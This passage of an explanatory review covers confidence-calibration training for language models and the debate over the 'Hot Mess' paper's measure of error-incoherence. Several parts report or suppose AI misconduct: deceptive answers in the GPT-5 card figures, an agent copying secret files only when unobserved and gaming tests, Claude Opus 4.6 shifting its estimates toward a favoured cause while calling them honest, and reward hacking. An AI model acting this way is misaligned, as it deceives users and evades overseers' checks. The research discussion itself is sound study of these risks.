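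Both signals were useful for deciding when to search for evidence. The model's answers exactly matched the key on 25.9% of questions without searching and 28.4% when it always searched. When the model used its trained confidence to decide, it searched on 48.1% of questions and matched the key on 41.6%. When it used the marker, it searched on 61.4% and matched the key on 40.9%. These comparisons include the effect of the training on the answers themselves, so better timing of the searches may not explain the whole gain. The experiments covered only factual questions, not programming or long tasks with many actions.

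### Separate rewards before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* trains a model to rate its confidence twice, once before it reasons and once after it answers. The reward compares the first rating with the share of runs that solved the question, and the second with the outcome of that particular run.

The researchers trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 math problems with numerical answers. They had to train the early confidence on its own first, for 400 of the 500 training steps in the smaller model and 100 in the larger. Otherwise the early estimates collapsed to a few values and never recovered. The algorithm learns from differences between runs of the same question, and the early estimates barely differed, so the other rewards outweighed their signal.

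On new problems of the same kind, the 7B model had an ECE of 0.028, against 0.092 for RLCR and 0.208 before training. Its accuracy was 78.0%, about a point below that of a model trained only for correctness. For the 30B model, the improvement in ECE over RLCR was negligible (0.022 against 0.029), and RLCR's AUROC was slightly higher. The researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same problems they report results on, so the figures probably overstate performance somewhat.

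Another method in the same comparison had the 30B model state its confidence only before answering, and reached an ECE of 0.023 with an AUROC of 0.508. The model had in effect learned to state its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

### Why confidence still bunches on a few values

Even after calibration training, models tend to use only a few confidence values. Wang and colleagues found that before reinforcement learning, three small models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, although many of their answers were wrong. After they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, a calibration method, its accuracy was 39.1 points lower on the harder of two sets of math problems, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

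The reward is greatest at the true probability, but the model can only learn from numbers it actually writes during training. Suppose the model states confidence value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and the expected reward for that value is $u_i$. If $\eta_i$ is the internal score that controls how often the model picks the value, and $J$ is the average reward over all values, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

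Training pushes a model more weakly toward a better confidence value when the model rarely states that value. For example, suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, but it states 95% in 99 runs out of 100 and 30% in the other. The push toward 30% is about 25 times weaker than if the model stated the two values equally often. With eight runs per question, the chance that 30% appears even once is only 8%.

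Fan and colleagues identify another way training pushes confidence toward fixed values. If a model's confidence in the same answer varies from run to run, its average Brier penalty rises by the variance of that confidence. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, a model that alternates between 60% and 80% has the right average confidence, but its average penalty is 0.01 higher than if it always gave 70%. Training therefore favors one number for each answer. In practice, different answers also share the same number, though this penalty doesn't require that.

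Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They collect 50 runs per question and label each run with the average of the share of all runs that were right and that run's outcome, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. On a question the model solves 60% of the time, right answers get a label of 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the labels still average 60% across all the runs. They pick equal numbers of examples for every label so that the model trains on the whole range of confidence levels. The model learns the confidence labels from all the examples but the reasoning only from the right ones, so it doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes.

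With this preparation, RLCR's ECE on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086, and its AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863. The preparation also lowered ECE with four other reward schemes, and in Gemma4-E2B, a model from another family. On AIME 2026, it lowered ECE at every reasoning budget the researchers tried. At 10,000 tokens, ECE fell from 0.227 to 0.110 at about the same accuracy.

Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, doesn't ask the model to write a number at all. It adds two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The confidence is the probability of the "high" token divided by the combined probability of both:

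$$c = \frac{\pi(\text{high})}{\pi(\text{high}) + \pi(\text{low})}$$

This number can take any value between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on a random draw. Training can also adjust it directly, because the algorithm can calculate how a small change in the model would change $c$. With a written number, the algorithm has only the reward that the number received.

The researchers tested CREDO on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On mathematics, the 8B model had an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.167 and 0.837 for RLCR. A user who wanted to accept only answers above a certain confidence would have 372 possible cut-offs with CREDO, but only 15 with RLCR. In the half of its answers it was most confident about, CREDO's model was right 98.6% of the time in mathematics and 88.5% in programming, compared with 95.2% and 80.9% for RLCR's model.

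Part of the problem therefore lies in the written number, which leaves out information the model has. Fan and colleagues instead averaged all the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. Without any new training, this raised AUROC from 0.837 to 0.855 for RLCR and from 0.820 to 0.886 for the model trained only on correctness, but calibration error hardly changed. Chat users would benefit from this average only if the developer displayed it.

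### Outside the training tasks

The proof that training rewards honest confidence applies only to the questions the model trains on. On other questions the model has to generalize, and there is no guarantee that its confidence will match its accuracy. The table compares ECE before and after calibration training on mathematics. The "other" columns show the average ECE across GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA for *CALIBER*, and across eight sets of general questions for the rows from Wang and colleagues.

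| Method and model | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Other, before | Other, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CALIBER*, 7B | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.472 | 0.157 |
| *CALIBER*, 30B | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.478 | 0.178 |
| RLCR, Qwen3-8B | 0.344 | 0.145 | 0.469 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT then RLCR, Qwen3-8B | 0.344 | 0.086 | 0.469 | 0.182 |

Training on mathematics greatly reduced error on other subjects, but the remaining error was two to eight times as large as on mathematics. Fan and colleagues tested mathematics-trained models on programming problems and programming-trained models on mathematics problems. CREDO kept its advantage over the other methods in both tests.

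SimpleQA was the hardest case. The 30B *CALIBER* model got about 5% of the questions right, with an ECE of 0.399 after training. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell from about 92% before training to about 45% after, which is a large improvement but still about nine times its accuracy.

Training for correctness without a calibration reward made models' stated confidence less well calibrated on subjects outside the training. The 30B model's expected calibration error (ECE) on GPQA rose from 0.248 to 0.400, and Wang and colleagues' average ECE on general questions rose from 0.469 to 0.515. Omitting a calibration reward may therefore hurt calibration most on subjects where the developer didn't train for accuracy.

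### What laboratories disclose

The largest model in these experiments has 30 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether the methods work equally well in the leading models of late 2026. Laboratories say little publicly about how they train those models to express confidence.

The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, describes a related kind of training in which OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, such as using a broken search tool or describing a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In tests with missing images, 9% of its responses were deceptive, compared with 87% for o3. With broken browsing tools, 11% were deceptive, compared with 61% for o3. On AbstentionBench, which includes many questions with no proper answer, gpt-5-thinking abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

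Those rewards teach a model to abstain when a task is impossible, but not to distinguish a 60% chance from a 90% chance on a question that has an answer. The much smaller gain on AbstentionBench suggests that the training generalizes only partly. The card's description of this training doesn't mention a reward for accurate probabilities.

Outsiders can't easily infer how a model was trained from its behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol states 90% confidence or more on almost every answer, which might mean that OpenAI never rewarded calibration, but small models bunch their confidence in much the same way even after explicit calibration training. Gemini 4's low hallucination rate could likewise come from a penalty for wrong answers, a reward for abstaining, or calibrated confidence with a strict threshold for answering.

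## What incoherence means and how it is measured

Running a model on the same question repeatedly can measure its confidence and show whether its errors follow a pattern. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used repeated runs to study what kind of errors reasoning models make. On the questions that models reasoned about for longest, a larger share of the error varied between runs, and the researchers called such errors more "incoherent". The word started a dispute, partly because it has several other meanings.

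### Four kinds of coherence

Researchers use "coherence" and "consistency" for at least four different properties.

| Property | What the researcher compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between runs | Answers to the same question in separate runs | The model answers B in six runs and C in four |
| No contradiction within a trace | Statements in one chain of thought | The trace treats a number as even, then as odd |
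| Agreement between trace and answer | The trace's conclusion and the final answer | The trace concludes B, but the answer is C |
| Steady pursuit of one goal | An agent's actions over a long task | An agent told to make a profit starts giving its stock away |

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose a coat costs $80 and is 25% off. In all ten runs, the model works out a price of $60 in its trace but gives $20, the size of the discount, as its final answer. Its runs agree with each other, but its answer doesn't match its trace. Another model misreads the discount as 20% in half its runs. Its trace and final answer are both $64 in those runs and both $60 in the others, so its answer always follows from its trace, but its runs disagree.

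A third model might be consistent but wrong, misreading the discount every time and always answering $64, with a tidy trace that leads to that number. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which models that applied a concept more consistently in related tasks also tended to be more vulnerable to known mistakes.

Agreement between runs is the easiest property to test because it requires only the final results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents able to solve a task often failed to solve it every time. Across runs, they chose similar kinds of actions but took them in different orders. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can be unstable in how they reach an output even when the output stays the same.

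In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 read transcripts of safety tests and flag reasoning that didn't connect to the answer. The share it flagged ranged from 0% to 26% across models and tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, 26%, on multiple-choice questions about the stages of a model's training, but its rate on open-ended moral questions was 1%. Google provides only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so some of the apparent gaps may be steps the summary left out. The rates also include reasoning that was too thin to support any answer, and Claude missed all five outright contradictions that Santano had planted as a test.

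Santano's check doesn't establish that a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model can write a neat argument for an answer it reached for a different reason.

Steady pursuit of a goal matters most on long tasks. Vending-Bench tests this by having an agent run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model in some runs falls into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovers. The meltdowns are not clearly linked to the model running out of room for earlier text. This failure to pursue the goal steadily also makes results vary between runs, because it happens in only some of them.

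### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues measured how consistent a model's errors are between runs. They adapted a standard statistical tool, the bias-variance decomposition. Statisticians usually retrain a model many times to study how its predictions change, but Hägele and colleagues kept the model fixed and ran it many times on the same question.

The squared-error version is the simplest. Write each answer to a four-option question as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. Let $f$ be the answer in one run, $\hat f$ the average over all runs, and $y$ the right answer in the same form. Then

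$$\underbrace{E\lVert y-f\rVert^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\lVert y-\hat f\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{E\lVert \hat f-f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

The squared bias is the distance from the average answer to the right one, and the variance is the spread of the individual answers around their average. For a set of questions, error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error:

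$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its runs. A correct answer has an error of 0, and a wrong answer has an error of 2 because it is off by 1 on the correct option and by 1 on the option the model chose. The average error is therefore 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

If the wrong runs split evenly over the three wrong options, the average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The squared bias is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The variance is the remaining 0.72 of the total error of 1.2, so error-incoherence is 0.72/1.2 = 0.6.

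If the wrong runs all choose the same option, the average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0). The squared bias rises to 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 and the variance falls to 0.48, so error-incoherence is 0.4. The model is right just as often, but its mistakes are more alike. If it chose the same wrong option in every run, variance and error-incoherence would both be 0.

| Answers to one question | Accuracy | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
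|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong runs split evenly | 40% | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Wrong runs all choose one option | 40% | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Always the same wrong option | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Blind guessing | 25% | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Wrong runs all choose one option | 80% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

The last row shows how error-incoherence can rise while a model improves. Compared with the second row, accuracy has doubled and the error has fallen by two-thirds. Bias and variance both fell, but bias fell more, so variance makes up a larger share of the error. When all the wrong runs choose one option, the variance is $2a(1-a)$ and the error is $2(1-a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy, so error-incoherence equals the accuracy.

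Blind guessing scores only 0.5 because the average of many blind guesses is far from the right answer, and that distance counts as bias. A score near 1 means that the average over many runs would be almost exactly right.

Across a set of questions, two models with equal accuracy can differ widely in error-incoherence. One model might always get nine questions out of ten right and always give the same wrong answer to the tenth, so its accuracy is 90% and its error-incoherence is 0. Another might get each of the ten right in 90% of runs and give the same wrong answer to that question in the rest. Its accuracy is also 90%, but its error-incoherence is 0.9. A user could improve the second model's results by taking the most common of several answers to each question, but not the first's.

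The study's main charts for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic version. If $f_c$ is the probability that the model gives to the right option, the error in one run is $-\ln f_c$, and

$$E[-\ln f_c] = -\ln \bar f_c + E\Big[\sum_k \bar f_k \ln\frac{\bar f_k}{f_k}\Big]$$

Here $\bar f$ is a geometric average of the model's probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. The first term on the right is the bias. The second is the variance, expressed as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

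The logarithm of zero is infinite, so Hägele and colleagues replaced zeros with roughly one in a trillion, which gives a completely confident wrong answer an error of 27.6. If every run names a single option, the two 40% examples have an error-incoherence of 0.999 and 0.67, instead of 0.6 and 0.4. In the KL version, the first example has almost no bias because the right answer is the most common one. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, although Hägele and colleagues report similar trends in both. The leading models in the main charts gave a probability for each option, which makes errors as extreme as 27.6 less common.

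### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The models answered questions from GPQA, MMLU (a general-knowledge test) and a set of safety questions. They also worked as agents on SWE-bench, where the task is to fix real software bugs.

The researchers ran each model at least 30 times per question. On GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of sample questions in the prompt, with three runs for each set. The variance on these benchmarks therefore includes the effects of both prompt changes and random sampling.

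On SWE-bench, the error is the share of unit tests that the model's code fails. A unit test is a small program that checks one piece of behavior. If the code passes a test in 70% of runs, the error on that test is 0.3, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and error-incoherence is 0.21 / 0.3 = 0.7. The decomposition uses only whether each test passed or failed, so if an agent fails the same test in all 30 runs, each time because of a different bug, the error counts as pure bias.

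The safety questions cover topics such as whether the model would accept being disconnected, and each has one option labeled as aligned. Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every run of one question, which the researchers picked as an extreme case. They also removed the options and let the models answer freely. Free answers have no fixed target, so bias is undefined. The researchers instead converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely the 30 lists were spread.

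They sorted the questions by average reasoning length (or, for SWE-bench, by number of actions), divided them into equal groups and computed error-incoherence for each group. It rose with length in every setting they highlight. On GPQA, the rate of increase varied between model families but was nearly identical for Qwen3 models of all sizes. On SWE-bench, o3-mini started with the lowest error-incoherence and had the steepest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose less. The spread of free-form answers to safety questions also grew with length, with a few exceptions.

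The result is weakest for the multiple-choice safety questions. Hägele and colleagues left out the question sets that showed no noticeable trend, so readers can't tell from the charts how common the trend is. Some of the remaining sets are noisy.

Accuracy was lower in the groups with longer reasoning, so the trend could reflect harder questions rather than longer reasoning. To test this, the researchers compared short and long runs on the same question, changed the reasoning budget, and averaged several answers. The next section examines those tests.

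Harder tasks cause more mistakes, but this alone does not explain the trend, because a mistake that a model makes in every run counts as bias. In the examples above, where every question in a set is equally hard, error-incoherence falls as accuracy falls, which is the opposite of what the study found. Some readers nevertheless considered the trend trivial. In the comments under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critical post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the share of error due to mistakes must rise because harder tasks cause more of them.

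Real sets mix different kinds of questions, though, and a set of easy questions may contain only a few that the model ever gets wrong. These could be questions on which the model has a firm misconception, or questions with a wrong answer in the key, like those in Humanity's Last Exam. The decomposition assumes that the key is correct, so a model that always gives the true answer to a mislabeled question counts as consistently wrong. If wrong labels are equally common in easy and hard questions, they account for more of the error on the easy ones and make errors there look more consistent.

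### Model size

Hägele and colleagues tested whether larger models make more consistent errors by running Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on the same MMLU questions. They grouped the questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Accuracy rose with model size in every group, and rose fastest on the hardest questions. Errors became more consistent with size on easy questions, but on the hardest they became less consistent or stayed about the same, a trend the researchers describe as noisy.

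Both parts of the error fell with size, but not equally fast. If $N$ is the number of parameters, and the squared bias falls as $AN^{-\alpha}$ and the variance as $BN^{-\beta}$, then

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{1}{1 + (A/B)\,N^{\beta-\alpha}}$$

Error-incoherence rises with size whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, meaning bias falls faster than variance. For example, suppose the bias and variance parts of the error both start at 0.5, and a tenfold increase in size cuts them to 0.25 and 0.35. The total error falls from 1 to 0.6, while error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.58. In the Qwen3 results, bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones.

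Wrong labels could produce part of the result on easy questions. Suppose three of 100 easy questions have a wrong answer key, and every model gives the true answer to those three. A small model that gets each of the other 97 right in 90% of runs, and picks the same wrong option in the rest, has an error-incoherence of 0.69. A large model that gets each right in 99% of runs has an error-incoherence of 0.24, because most of its remaining error comes from the wrong key. The study doesn't show how large this effect is, but it is a reason not to take the trend as evidence that larger models hold firmer wrong beliefs.

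The researchers repeated the analysis on GPQA and with two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions tended to rise with model size, except for Llama 3 on MMLU. RobertM, looking at the same charts, notes that error-incoherence for Gemma 3 fell with size in four of the five groups and rose only slightly in the hardest. He thinks the rises for Qwen3 look like noise, and that the abstract's statement that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings" is technically true but selective.

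The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. The blog post accompanying the paper describes the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent, and in the paper, reasoning length predicted incoherence much better than model size did. When results are averaged over all difficulties, they don't support a general rule that larger models make less consistent errors. The evidence does cast doubt on the idea that size alone will make errors on hard questions consistent.

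The paper also includes an older survey by Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors. Five people ranked 60 entities, including animals, famous humans, organizations and AI models, by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well an entity's behavior fits the pursuit of a single set of goals. The entities judged smarter tended to be judged less coherent. The survey can't confirm what the experiments found, because they measured agreement between runs.

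### A model trained to imitate an optimizer

The researchers also built a small artificial task in which the goal is known exactly. An optimizer is a procedure that improves something step by step, and here it walks down to the lowest point of a valley. The valley is the function

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\mathsf T}A(x-b)$$

where $x$ is a position given by four numbers, $b$ is the lowest point and $A$ sets the shape. They made the valley 50 times more steeply curved in one direction than in another, which makes it hard to descend efficiently. A conventional program produced 20,000 descents of 4,096 steps each. The team then trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each next step, writing it out digit by digit as a language model would.

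In the test, every model took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting positions, always building on its own earlier steps. The bias is the distance from the average end point to the lowest point, and the variance is the spread of the end points. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps for all the models, although it leveled off for small models once they could no longer follow the right path. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster with model size than variance did.

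Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to carry out a long sequence of steps reliably. This bears on the AI safety question of whether a capable system is more likely to pursue the wrong goal effectively or the right goal ineffectively. RobertM objects that the small models' bias comes from a lack of ability, not a preference for some other end point. A commenter replies that the faster fall in bias is still some evidence that models learn the right target first, though how strong that evidence is remains open.

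The design limits that evidence in two ways. First, every training example led towards the same lowest point, so the models had no wrong goal to learn. Second, the models always chose their most likely next digit, so the variance in this task comes from different starting positions. If those positions surround the lowest point evenly, a model that always stops halfway there has end points spread evenly around it. The average end point is then the lowest point itself, so the decomposition counts the whole error as variance, even though the model makes the same mistake every time.

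### The dispute over the word

RobertM mainly objects that the paper, the blog post and the researchers' Twitter posts define "incoherence" narrowly but draw conclusions from its ordinary meaning. He gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent, yet it hardly ever fails. A broken model that gives the same output to every question is perfectly coherent by this definition.

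Another commenter compared the paper to a practice that a 1976 essay criticized, in which AI researchers name a technical quantity after a human trait and then report discoveries about the trait. Someone else pointed out that varied behavior can serve a goal well. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so an ideal player's moves vary from game to game even though the player always wants to win.

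In a reply under RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors accepted part of the criticism and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had studied. The author distinguished this from two other things people may mean by coherence: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript resemble each other. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for AI far more capable than people.

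Hägele and colleagues then revised both texts. In the blog post, they now mostly use the term "error incoherence" and explain that they care about what the errors look like rather than how often they happen. They had described their results as "evidence" about future failures and now call them "a piece of evidence". They also changed the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to say that scale doesn't imply more coherent errors, and replaced a warning about unpredictable AI with a paragraph on the limits of their method.

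The revision is incomplete, because the paper's abstract still says that models become "more incoherent", and the blog post's summary still contrasts incoherence with "systematic misalignment", as if all bias were misalignment. The narrower name resolves most of the dispute about vocabulary, but not whether the experiments support conclusions about the models. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* treats that as a separate problem and objects to the test that compares short and long runs on the same question.

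A further proposal, from one reader of the study, is that variance combines at least three kinds of failure:

- The agent had the information it needed but lost track of it over a long task.
- The agent never looked for the information, although it could have checked or asked.
- The agent had all the information and weighed it wrongly.

These causes would need different remedies, and a researcher could try to tell them apart by changing one thing at a time. If repeating an early instruction just before the decisive step prevents the failure, the agent had probably lost track of that instruction. If prompting the agent to ask for more information prevents the failure, it had probably not looked for the information it needed. The reader expects lost information to explain most of the rise in variance on long tasks, but this is only a prediction. A weighing error could also recur in every run,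 and would then show up as bias.

### What the measure says about wrong goals

The study began with a question about misalignment, the worry that an AI system will competently pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. It found that, for several 2025 models, errors were less repeatable on questions with long reasoning than on those with short reasoning. If a model had been steadily pursuing a wrong answer for some hidden reason, those errors should have been more alike. So the results are evidence against that explanation for the failures on these tasks.

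Going from there to claims about future systems is a much bigger step. Bias on a science quiz usually comes from a misconception or a gap in knowledge, which few people would call a goal. A low share of bias on such a quiz is therefore weak evidence about whether the same model has goals of its own in other settings.

Error-incoherence can also be high when an agent consistently pursues a wrong goal. For example, an agent might want to copy secret files but do so only when it believes nobody is watching, which happens in one run out of 100. In the other 99 it does its job. With two possible outcomes, error-incoherence equals the share of good runs, here 0.99. That score makes the failures look like random accidents, even though the agent follows the same plan in every run. If the agent recognizes every test and behaves well in all of them, there is no error to decompose.

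A commenter under RobertM's post defended a weaker link between the measure and misalignment, arguing that a very capable model with the wrong goal should usually know the best way to reach that goal and would take it every time. Its failures should then be consistent, so finding that capable models fail inconsistently counts somewhat against the theory that capability will outpace alignment. RobertM replied that a deceptive model could look friendly and incoherent for as long as anyone was measuring it.

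Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, the distance between a model's behavior and the training objective, and the distance between that objective and what the developers wanted. Better training can reduce the first part along with the variance, but it won't correct a wrong objective. The researchers expect the second part to dominate when developers specify the objective badly, so they recommend more work on reward hacking, where a model earns its reward in ways the developers didn't intend.

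Testing whether agents pursue a goal steadily requires giving them one and then putting it under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund while the simulation pushed them towards other aims. Recent models kept to the goal well. But when they took over from weaker agents that had already drifted, and could see the record of what those agents had done, they often drifted too. Steadiness also carries risks, because an agent needs it to carry out a long deception.

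## Whether long reasoning causes inconsistent answers

Reasoning models tend to write more when they get a question wrong. In *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, the median reasoning trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, depending on the benchmark. Some of this difference comes from the questions themselves, because people also tend to take longer on the questions where models write more. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares people's response times on abstract puzzles with the trace lengths of five reasoning models. The correlations were weak, between 0.16 and 0.30, but positive for every model.

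This is a problem for the main result of Hägele and colleagues, who found that error-incoherence (the share of error that varies between runs) was higher on questions with longer reasoning. They acknowledge that sorting questions by reasoning length also selects for difficulty. GPQA's human difficulty labels don't help separate the two, because average reasoning length was about the same in the three hardest categories.

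If long reasoning itself causes inconsistent errors, three things have to be true:

1. On the same question, a model's longer runs show more error-incoherence than its shorter runs.
2. Nothing earlier in the run, such as a confused start, produces both the length and the inconsistency.
3. Making the model reason for longer raises error-incoherence when nothing else changes.

A forecast about future AI systems also needs the effect to survive as models get better at catching their own mistakes.

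### Shorter and longer runs on the same question

To test the effect of length on a fixed question, Hägele and colleagues split each question's 30 runs at the median length into a shorter and a longer half. For the software bugs in SWE-bench, they measured length by number of actions. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half on both GPQA and SWE-bench. Both halves contain the same questions, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the higher error-incoherence.

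With accuracy about equal, the difference means that the wrong answers were more scattered in the longer runs.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers found that their estimates settle at around 30 runs, but each half has only 15. This should affect both halves about equally, so it probably didn't create the difference. The GPQA runs also used ten different sets of sample questions in the prompt. If some sets made the model write more, the two halves would differ in their prompts as well as their length. The SWE-bench runs didn't vary the sample questions and showed the same pattern, so those questions can't be the whole explanation.

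Length and accuracy can be related even when the two halves have similar accuracy. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that on questions a model can sometimes solve, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of the correct runs, and lower for much shorter and much longer runs. A split at the median puts one of these low-accuracy groups in each half, so the averages can match even though the longest runs are unusually inaccurate. On easy questions and on the hardest ones, length made little difference to accuracy.

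### What else could link length and inconsistency

Alternatively, longer runs might reach a wider range of answers because more answers can be defended at length than briefly. A rule of thumb might point to option B, for example, while an argument for C or D takes several pages. The variation would then come from the question, whichever model was answering it. Length would still matter, since a model has to write a lot to reach C or D, but the result would be weak evidence about whether models become less coherent when they reason for a long time.

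An uncertain start could also cause both the length and the inconsistency. In some runs, a model might find a promising approach immediately, follow it and stop. In others, it might try several approaches without finding a promising one, then give whichever answer seemed best when it stopped. The second kind of run would be longer and its errors would vary more, but the length wouldn't be the cause. Comparing runs on the same question can't rule this out, because how hard it is for the model to find an approach can vary from run to run.

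In *Value Leakage*, a study of bias in models' estimates, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which the first result seems to have prolonged the reasoning trace. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that the user would donate to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would benefit the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised this to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest.

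If the first estimate had been below 40 million, the model would have had less reason to continue. Betley and colleagues report that Claude models often adjust their estimates in this way until the result benefits the good cause. The length of such a trace probably depends partly on the first estimate, so a comparison of long and short runs would also be a comparison of runs with different first estimates.

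Different runs on the same question can also follow different plans. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) sampled 25 models many times on the same questions and paired short and long runs that used the same plan, with the longer run having at least 1.5 times as many tokens. Before matching, longer traces tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.252 between length and accuracy for the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B. After matching, the difference almost disappeared. For 13 reasoning models from several developers, the longer runs were only 0.5 percentage points less accurate on a set of mathematics problems.

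Wang and Reid measured accuracy, so their result doesn't directly contradict the finding on error-incoherence. But it suggests that the longer half of a question's runs contains more of the attempts in which the model had to fall back on a harder route. If those routes lead to more varied answers, matching runs by plan might also remove much of the difference in error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues didn't match runs this way.

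### Larger budgets and naturally longer runs

Raising the reasoning budget is a better test of cause and effect because the researcher makes the change, whereas the length of a natural run can depend on how confused the model is. Hägele and colleagues tested o3-mini and o4-mini on GPQA at low, medium and high effort, and Claude Sonnet 4 with budgets from 1,024 to about 16,000 tokens. Larger budgets improved accuracy. They also slightly reduced error-incoherence in o3-mini and o4-mini but not Sonnet 4, whereas we would expect an increase if length by itself made errors less consistent. The reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between naturally short and naturally long runs.

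Both results can be true. A model's longest runs may be long because they went badly, while a larger budget gives every run more chance to recover.

Suppose, for example, that a model has a fixed misconception about one question in ten and always gives the same wrong answer to it. On the other nine, it is right in 80% of short runs and 90% of long ones. When it gets one of these nine wrong, it always gives the same wrong answer in short runs, but in long runs its wrong answers are split evenly among three options.

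| | Shorter runs | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Low budget | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| High budget | 0.43 | 0.44 |

At either reasoning budget, error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from mistakes that vary from run to run, is higher in longer runs than in shorter ones. Raising the budget lowers it in both groups. The larger budget corrects some of the varying mistakes but does not correct the misconception repeated across runs, so that misconception accounts for more of the remaining error.

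Hägele and colleagues think that larger budgets probably help through better backtracking and error correction, but the developers haven't published how the settings work. In the open Qwen3 models, the researchers looked for signs of self-correction by counting how often "Wait" appeared relative to trace length. They found no clear relation with error-incoherence on GPQA. On MMLU, more frequent use of "Wait" went with higher error-incoherence, which they suggest may reflect overcautious review. The measure is crude because a model can write "Wait" without finding a mistake.

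Forcing a model to keep thinking can have a different effect from offering it a larger budget. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) lengthened traces with prompts such as "Wait". Accuracy rose at first and then fell, and the paper suggests that each added round of thinking spreads the model's answers over a wider range.

Their explanation is similar to what happens when a dart player aims slightly to one side of the target. If the throws are tightly grouped, nearly all of them miss. A wider spread produces more hits up to a point, then fewer as the throws become too scattered. On this account, variance rises as reasoning gets longer, even while accuracy is improving.

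Of these experiments, this one tests length most directly, and it supports the causal claim. But Hägele and colleagues note that inserting words into a trace may not reproduce what happens when a model overthinks without prompting. A model forced to continue after finishing its argument may doubt a good answer for no good reason. The effect would then come from the interruption rather than the number of tokens.

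### How small errors accumulate

Hägele and colleagues propose that a model makes small random errors as it works, and that each later step builds on the text that contains them. Unless something corrects the errors, they add up, and two runs that began alike diverge. The researchers offer this as a reason to expect the pattern, but they didn't test it.

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, give a mathematical version of this idea. They treat reasoning as a series of attempts to move a belief closer to the right answer. In one dimension, if $e_k$ is the distance between the belief and the right answer after step $k$, then

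$$e_k = (1-\gamma\alpha)\,e_{k-1} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_k$$

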